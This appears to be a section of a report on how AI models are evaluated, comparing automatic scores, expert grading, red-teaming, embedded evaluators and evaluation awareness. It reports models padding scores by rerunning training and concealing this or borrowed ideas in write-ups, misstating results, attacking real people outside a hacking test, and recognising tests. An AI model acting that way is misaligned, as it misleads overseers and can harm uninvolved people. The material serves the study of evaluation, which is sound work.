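The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the higher score for the new model at its high effort setting, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. Three other recent models in its results table score between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. With 240 projects, the standard error is about 3 points, so the lead is far too large to be noise.

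Fable 5.2's lead is much smaller on AA-Briefcase, the test of office work in the Intelligence Index. It meets 66.1 percent of the rubric, and the same three models meet between 52.0 and 61.5 percent. The two tests contain different jobs, which may partly explain this, but partial credit also makes the differences between models look smaller. If a client accepts a job only when it meets ten criteria, a model that meets each one 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, will deliver an acceptable job 20 percent of the time. A model that meets each one 92 percent of the time will score only seven points higher on the rubric, but it will deliver an acceptable job 43 percent of the time.

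Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, show how much the two kinds of score can differ. They gave models regular tasks from their work at Epoch AI and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65 percent of the criteria. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

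A non-specialist could easily have missed one of the faults. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch has partly automated that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered is sensible if the aim is to find what they still can't do, but it also lowers the average score, so anyone who followed only that average would underestimate the models' progress.

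### Code that passes its tests

In software, experts and automatic tests can judge the same work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

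The automatic score counts every patch that passes the tests as a success, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which maintainers care about because other people will later have to read and change the code. More seriously, some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which narrowed the average gap between the five models' test pass rates and approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24. About a third of the apparent gap was therefore due to maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everyone's patches.

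METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This overstates the tests' reliability, since OpenAI's audit found dozens of tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution to only one task. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but correcting for the error rate it implies hardly changed the results.

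The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models lack the ability. GDPval offers some support for this, since GPT-5's success rate with expert graders rose by 5 points when OpenAI told it to check its layouts and calculations before finishing.

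### Judging AI's research

Research is harder to grade than code, because even specialists may need months with a question before they can tell a good answer from a plausible one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test whose graders had already spent those months. The test used the central questions of two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. Researchers who had written the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, on a scale from 1 to 6.

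The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agent had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. It then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called its main inference "a huge leap". But the agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to its own computing set-up, so it would have passed a benchmark of technical steps.

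Automatic reviewers agreed with the experts more than one might expect. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, but the agent's own reviewing program, which was given only the finished paper, never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, though it mixed the fatal ones in with trivial ones and usually returned a "weak reject". Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether such a program would recognise a good one. This makes it hard to interpret *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), in which AI reviewers rated a different agent's papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop. Those ratings had not been calibrated against human decisions.

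Kirgis and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their method. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and the result fits that view. The graders assessed only two papers, although a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into nearly all the same problems.

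An alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. This removes the bias but lets developers choose which results to report. If reviewers accept a mediocre paper one time in five, a developer who submits ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one acceptance and need not mention the others. Developers who tested many private variants on Arena selected from voters' ratings in the same way.

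Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models a research task with a numerical score, then had people check how the models had earned their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 percent after accounting for slower training and for gains made outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not help.

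The models' own reports would have given a much better impression of their work. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, and did not disclose this.

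AI can be useful in research even when experts give its whole projects poor marks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. An agent that would waste six days working alone can still save a researcher a great deal of time by doing all the engineering, a benefit that expert grades for unaided work don't measure.

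### Whether the gap is evidence of gaming

METR's maintainers rejected patches for faults that the automatic tests did not measure, such as poor style. A model could have made the same mistakes even if its developer had never heard of SWE-bench. The gap therefore shows that the benchmark leaves out something its readers care about, but it is not evidence for premise 3.

If gaming were the main cause, the gap should widen as developers worked harder on the benchmark. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Even a clear widening could have another cause, since passing tests may be an easier skill to improve than writing code that other people like. A better test would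 compare the gap on a famous benchmark with the gap on a new one that developers have not been able to practise on.

The models in Owen and Bye's study did their gaming during the task, much as the agents in the security tests looked up solutions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their agent's records and found no significant cases. The agent tended to give up its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

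These studies support one part of the case for experts: specialists notice important faults that automatic scores miss. None of them tests Premise 5, that experts' verdicts remain more reliable under pressure from developers, because each records what experts thought of models whose developers had had little time to optimise for those particular graders. The Remote Labor Index has some protection against such optimisation, since 230 of its 240 projects are private. GDPval's 220 published tasks have less protection, and developers can use rubrics like the experts' in training.

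### Time, money and newer models

Expert grading costs far more than automatic grading. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour, and OpenAI collected nine for every task and model. If each comparison covered one model's work, grading a model on 220 tasks took about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year for one person. Grading takes much less time in the Remote Labor Index, where three graders each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on a project, but it still adds up to about 137 hours per model. The AI's work cost an average of $2.34 per project, less than most people would charge for half an hour of grading.

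Guha and colleagues note that in law, the cost of expert grading rises with every product tested, and that mistakes can be subtle enough to need several trained readers. Lawyers also have no agreed standard for a good contract, so extra readers may not settle a dispute. Testing is therefore most expensive in markets with many similar-looking products, where buyers need it most. If an evaluator saves money by testing only the most popular products, small companies have no chance to show that theirs are better.

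Expert grading is also slow compared with the pace of new releases. METR published its results in March 2026, but the newest model it covered was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn. Owen and Bye had to add newer models because several came out between the design of their task and the final report. Buyers will often have to rely on an expert verdict about the predecessor of the current best model.

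The gap between AI and human professionals has clearly narrowed, at least on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. METR's study is too old to show whether automatic scores have moved closer to expert verdicts for the models of late 2026. Eleven minutes was enough for grading when most files were broken or unfinished, but Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer and graders to agree less often as AI work improves and the obvious faults disappear.

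## Expert red-teaming and independent evaluators

Red-teamers look for harmful or faulty behaviour that nobody has listed in advance, and they have done their job well if they find some. Specialists who grade an AI's finished work, by contrast, know what the client asked for. Armies and computer-security firms used red-teaming long before AI developers did. AI developers use it mostly for safety, because a fixed list of questions covers only the failures its author thought of.

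### From threat model to report

A red team starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, what they want and what resources they have. For a chatbot, it might describe a person with no scientific training who wants help with a weapon. For an agent, the threat may be the agent itself, if it could switch off the program that monitors it. The threat model determines what counts as a finding, so a rude answer matters to a company that wants a customer-service assistant but not to a team worried about weapons.

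The team then agrees with the developer on what it may use. This might be only the public product, a version that never refuses requests, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The probing is open-ended, so testers can base each question on the previous answer. A tester who notices that a model becomes careless in one kind of conversation can spend the rest of the week investigating it.

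When a red-teamer finds a fault, she has to judge its severity by considering how much harm it could do, how easily someone else could reproduce it, and whether the model provided more information than an ordinary web search would. Competent people can disagree about all of this. The team then writes a report, which the developer often sees before the public does.

Red-teamers make up their questions as they go, in response to the model they are testing, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same questions, written in advance. Developers can't train on questions that don't exist yet, so they lose the easiest way to game a test. They can still train against the kinds of fault that red-teamers usually look for, but that may well make the model safer. Because no two models face the same questions, red-teaming results don't form a ranking.

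### Two exercises at the British institute

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, describes two years of research on more than 30 of the most capable AI systems. AISI's red-teamers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested still had some weakness.

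The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak is about as easy to read as a benchmark score, but it depends on the searchers' skill as well as the model. A more skilful team would find one faster in the same model. Forty times ten minutes is also less than seven hours, which a determined attacker can spare, though he would probably lack the institute's skills. Once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it almost instantly.

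AISI's other exercise followed an accident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during a test of hacking ability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model through it again and questioned it about what it was allowed to do. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

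A fixed test could have recorded that the model went outside its task, but it took experts to show that its excuse did not hold up. The investigators had to change the scenario and ask the model new questions, which took them until October, three months after the incident.

Realistic tests also have dangers that multiple-choice exams don't. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, with staff monitoring the tests in real time and tighter limits on internet access.

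### When the testers find nothing

Red-teamers can prove that a fault exists with one reproducible example, but they can't prove that there are none, however long they search. Benchmarks have the same limit, but readers learn different things from a clean benchmark result than from a clean red-team report.

Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary conversation in 100,000. A service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times a day. A tester who samples 3,000 ordinary conversations at random will miss it 97 percent of the time. A red-teamer who knows where such faults tend to occur might trigger it once in every hundred attempts, and she would be almost certain to find it within 3,000 attempts.

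The random sample does have one advantage, which is that it gives a numerical limit on how common faults are. If 3,000 random conversations contain no fault, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that faults affect fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. That assurance is weak, and it holds only for conversations like the ones in the sample. A red-teamer's 3,000 failed attempts are probably better evidence of safety, but nobody can say how much better, because that depends on how much her skill raised her chances of finding a fault if one existed.

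Using two teams can help estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, then the first team found 40 percent of the second team's faults. If the teams searched independently and all the faults were equally easy to find, the first team's 12 faults are also about 40 percent of the total, which would be about 30. The teams have found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

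Lay readers will struggle to compare reports even when they can understand each one. If six people spend four months on model A and report 14 faults, while two people spend four days on model B and report 3, the counts don't show that A is worse, because its testers put in about 500 working days and B's put in eight. B's testers found faults about 13 times as fast per day, but that doesn't show that B is worse either, since the easiest faults turn up first. A reader would also need to know how severe the faults were, how skilled the teams were and what access each team had.

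### Models that suspect a test

Expert testing and benchmarks both rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens that assumption and is probably the most serious technical problem for both. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release for *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and found that it considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs.

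Other published figures are much lower, largely because they measure something else. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the stricter definition Anthropic used for later models. An investigator examines the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion appears to have shaped something the model chose to do.

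| Model | Share of transcripts or runs | What counts | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 29% | privately considers that it may be in a test | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | 32% | suspicion shapes a choice | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | suspicion shapes a choice | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | suspicion shapes a choice | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | suspicion shapes a choice | Anthropic |
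| Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% | considers that it may be in a test | AISI |

The four models that Anthropic measured in the stricter way, up to and including Mythos 5.2, show a modest rise. The testers used different scenarios and definitions, so the jump from 43 to 96 percent does not mean that the same behaviour doubled. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

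The 96 percent figure may not be a serious problem if the model also wonders whether it is being tested during most real work. If it does so in 90 percent of real jobs, the thought hardly distinguishes tests from real work, and the model has little basis for behaving differently. If it does so in only 5 percent, it can tell them apart quite well. Always suspecting a test is also dangerous, as Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real people and reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is a simulation.

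Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model shows no suspicion, but if it shows suspicion in 96 percent of runs, only 40 in every 1,000 remain. If the model misbehaved in 10 percent of those 40, the standard error of that rate would be almost 5 percentage points. The 40 runs would also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that conflicts. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test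 made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the wrong purpose moved its results in the opposite direction from the right one. For example, a model that meets a warning and thinks the test is about persistence may continue when it would have stopped in real work.

This is hard to reconcile with peralice's tentative finding that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when one added line identified the scenario as part of a benchmark. The line said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", so it may have revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The models may also differ. If knowing the purpose changes behaviour, a model's score can rise because the model has become better at guessing what evaluators want. The test would then overstate the model's safety, even though nobody had tried to game it.

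A person reading closely can catch some of this. On peralice's own benchmark of tempting scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first assumed the automatic graders had flagged those cases by mistake. Closer inspection showed that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

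cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its models suspect a test but says little about how much this changes their behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader who learns only that the share rose from 36 to 43 percent can't tell how far to discount the rest of the safety report. Experiments like OpenAI's, which change what the model believes about a test and leave the rest alone, would give a more useful number.

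### The case for deeper access

One response to models that suspect they are being tested is to rely less on tests. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for more emphasis on staged releases, live monitoring and incident response. Evaluators can do much of that only from inside the developer's company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gives three reasons why testing a finished model just before release isn't enough: models may be aware they are being evaluated, a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo also argues that final testing could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much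 earlier in development.

External evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to work. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, though sometimes she also sees the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal quantities, such as the probability it gives to each possible word. *White-box* access gives full access to the model's internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it can be made to do.

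Deeper access can let an evaluator see, for example, the probabilities a model assigns to words. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, she can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers she has already thought of, so she still needs open-ended searching.

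Time may be the tightest limit. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for each model, fix mistakes in their own software and repeat surprising results. This reduces both false alarms and missed faults, so developers benefit too, but a long evaluation can delay a launch. Deeper access raises the risk that trade secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts, can probably contain that risk.

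They group the possibilities into three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They hope the levels will clarify what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires but does not define.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use a confusingly similar label for something else. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which express how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. An AAL-1 audit lasts a limited time, covers a particular system and depends heavily on what the company provides. They call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more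 confidential material, take less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

An assurance level is short enough for a lay reader but easy to misread, because it grades the audit rather than the model. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a system is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, since a change to the model can make an audit out of date within days. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, though these contributors also know the present gaps best.

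Better access won't solve everything, because a model's written reasoning and actions are becoming less informative. Evaluators hope to learn from them what they can't learn from a test score. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

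### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as the first step in a broader call to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The companies promised "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended on September 21 that the assessments begin at once and be continuous, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

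Three days earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomes the companies' calls and sets five minimum conditions, mostly about the evaluators' independence and what they may see and publish. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit evaluator Transluce, signed it in a personal capacity.

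Eight weeks later, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that met only some of the conditions. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No ownership by the company, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings | No payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, equipment and workspace |
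| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI has signed up four organisations |
| Publication, with only temporary redactions for a few critical interests | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Protection against retaliation | Transluce mentions none |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |

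Transluce says that this isn't comparable to employee-level access, but it keeps control of its report's conclusions and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI's foundation will get the full report, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. The ban on publishing results for internal models is the most serious restriction, because the danger models pose before release was a main reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

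OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the other three organisations as Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The staff will look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and check whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

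In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the programme falls well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees matter, she said, because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right, since OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily.

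Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that the companies' promises of access produce useful results. Suppose a company gives an evaluator 300 records of its agents' work and she finds nothing wrong. If the company chose the records, she learns very little about its agents in general. If she drew them at random from the full set, she can conclude that fewer than about 1 percent of all the records contain a fault she would recognise. An outside reader would also need to know who chose the records, which is why the right to publish the conditions of the work matters so much.

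Although a company can't train its model on a red-teamer's questions, the terms also let it influence the result in a way that a benchmark doesn't, by deciding who comes in, for how long and whether they return. The Forum has a written standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard misses obvious ties such as pending job offers.

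### Whether companies act on findings

A sound finding does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what happened after government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued 449 evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

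For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers do use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. So 86 percent is better read as the share of significant findings for which outsiders can't tell whether the company did anything, which is a serious problem but a lesser one than neglect.

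Governments did little better. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The people arguing for stronger outside evaluation overlap a good deal. Stephen Casper, who led the Belfer study, also co-wrote the two January papers and GovAI's recommendations, and signed the September letter. This overlap doesn't make the count wrong, but it means the five publications shouldn't be treated as independent opinions. It would help if someone with no stake in the debate repeated the classification, since deciding which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate requires expert judgement.

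The Belfer Center study compares AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures requiring companies to respond to findings and someone to check the fixes. As an easy first step, evaluators could rerun the scenario that exposed a fault on each new version of the model and publish the results. Even a lay reader could follow a record of the same fault in three successive models. But the scenario would then be a fixed test, and the developer could train the model to pass it.

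## How expert judgement fails and becomes a metric again

Premise 5 is that expert judgement withstands pressure from developers better than public metrics do. Researchers have long studied how well experts' judgements agree with formulas, with later events and with one another, mostly in psychology, medicine and academic publishing.

### Experts against formulas and against each other

Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* examined forecasts such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can weigh the facts of a case in her head, or a clerk can put them into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 such comparisons. The formula was clearly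 more accurate in 63, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The formula's advantage persisted even against experienced clinicians, and clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person.

Meehl accepted that experts are sometimes right to overrule a formula. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can ignore the prediction. AI evaluators want experts partly for such cases, since a model may fail in a way that no test was designed to catch. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and they lose more accuracy by overruling the formula when it is right than they gain by overruling it when it is wrong.

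This research damages premise 5 less than it seems to. Fitting a formula requires known outcomes, and evaluators rarely learn which model would have served a buyer best. The patients in these studies also had little to gain by fooling the formula. Suppose a formula is right 80 percent of the time and an expert 70 percent, and that gaming lowers the formula's accuracy by five points a year and the expert's by one. After two and a half years, the expert would be more accurate. Meehl's and Grove's studies are evidence about starting accuracy, but premise 5 is about rates of decline, which hardly anyone has measured.

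Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 166 papers separately. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them (26 percent). Committees that accepted 22.5 percent of papers at random, roughly the conference's real rate, would have disagreed on 35 percent. Either committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

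Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 programme, later compared reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. The scores predicted citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. If experts who evaluate AI models are similar, a buyer should trust them more when they reject a model than when they rank one good model above another.

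The closest precedent for a return to experts is *The Metric Tide* (2015), a review of British research assessment led by James Wilsdon. Panels of academics read and grade universities' research, and the grades help decide how public money is shared out. The review considered whether citation counts and similar figures could replace the panels. It compared these figures with the panels' grades for about 150,000 pieces of work and found that they often did not match. It recommended keeping peer review and using the figures to support it.

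That comparison counts every disagreement against the metrics, although the NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second panel would also have disagreed with the first quite often. The panels also produce a metric of their own. They give each piece of work a grade of up to four stars, a formula turns the grades into funding, and newspapers turn them into league tables, so universities still have a number to pursue.

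### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

Averaging over more experts reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't help if they all lean the same way. AI evaluators depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to favour developers.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. They doubt that evaluation organisations are independent, because these organisations advertise developers as partners and exchange staff with them. They also argue that a test result matters only if a law stops companies from releasing a model that fails, so money spent on evaluation would be better spent on campaigning for such a law. Finally, they think that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company may carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous,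 when it should have to show that the model is safe.

Defenders of evaluation reply that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that legislators find it easier to require a test that somebody already knows how to run. They accept that staff move back and forth, but say this also happens between banks and their regulators, since few people understand either subject. They would rather judge evaluators by their particular decisions than by their former employers or housemates. Critics answer that outsiders cannot see most of those decisions, so they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as who used to work where.

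The first two criticisms are about whether findings lead to action, and they would apply equally to a perfect benchmark. The third bears directly on premise 5, and the problem it describes can arise even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company gives access to the most lenient of ten equally competent evaluators whose strictness is normally distributed. On average, that evaluator will be about 1.5 standard deviations more lenient than the typical one. Developers gained in the same way when they tested many variants on Arena and published the luckiest, but here the company selects the evaluator instead of the variant. Even a strict evaluator may soften her report if she thinks the company favours lenient ones. The conditions that evaluators have demanded for working inside companies would limit the problem only if companies could not choose evaluators who demand less.

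Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, also worry that the owners of private tests could collude with a developer. They propose a system closer to a supervised school exam, in which a network of validators would write and review secret questions and record a digital fingerprint of each before use. The validators would later reveal a random sample so that others could check that nobody had changed the questions. Validators who broke the rules would lose standing. Any team could enter a model for the cost of the computing.

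This would make it harder for a developer to pick its examiner. However, the fingerprints prove only that a question is unchanged. Validators would still have to judge whether the question is good, and they would need to be both expert and independent.

### Graders who know less than the model

In some fields, models now outperform the people who grade them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers that models from September 2024 gave on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. By April 2025, the unedited answers of OpenAI's best models scored higher than those of doctors. OpenAI conceded that the test may favour the models because doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

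OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later comparison in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, higher than the physician-written ones on every quality it considered. The panel also found fewer missed warning signs in the model's answers. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result is plausible given the earlier one.

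A panel can recognise an answer better than its own, much as a music critic can recognise a better pianist, but it has more trouble when it is wrong about the facts. Suppose a panel marks yes-or-no questions and holds the correct view on 90 percent of them. A model that is always right will score 90 percent, while one that has learned the panel's opinions, mistakes included, will score 100. Training a model to match the panel's opinions therefore makes it more accurate up to a point, after which its accuracy falls while its score keeps rising.

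One remedy is to give the grader an AI assistant. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, but reported fewer false ones.

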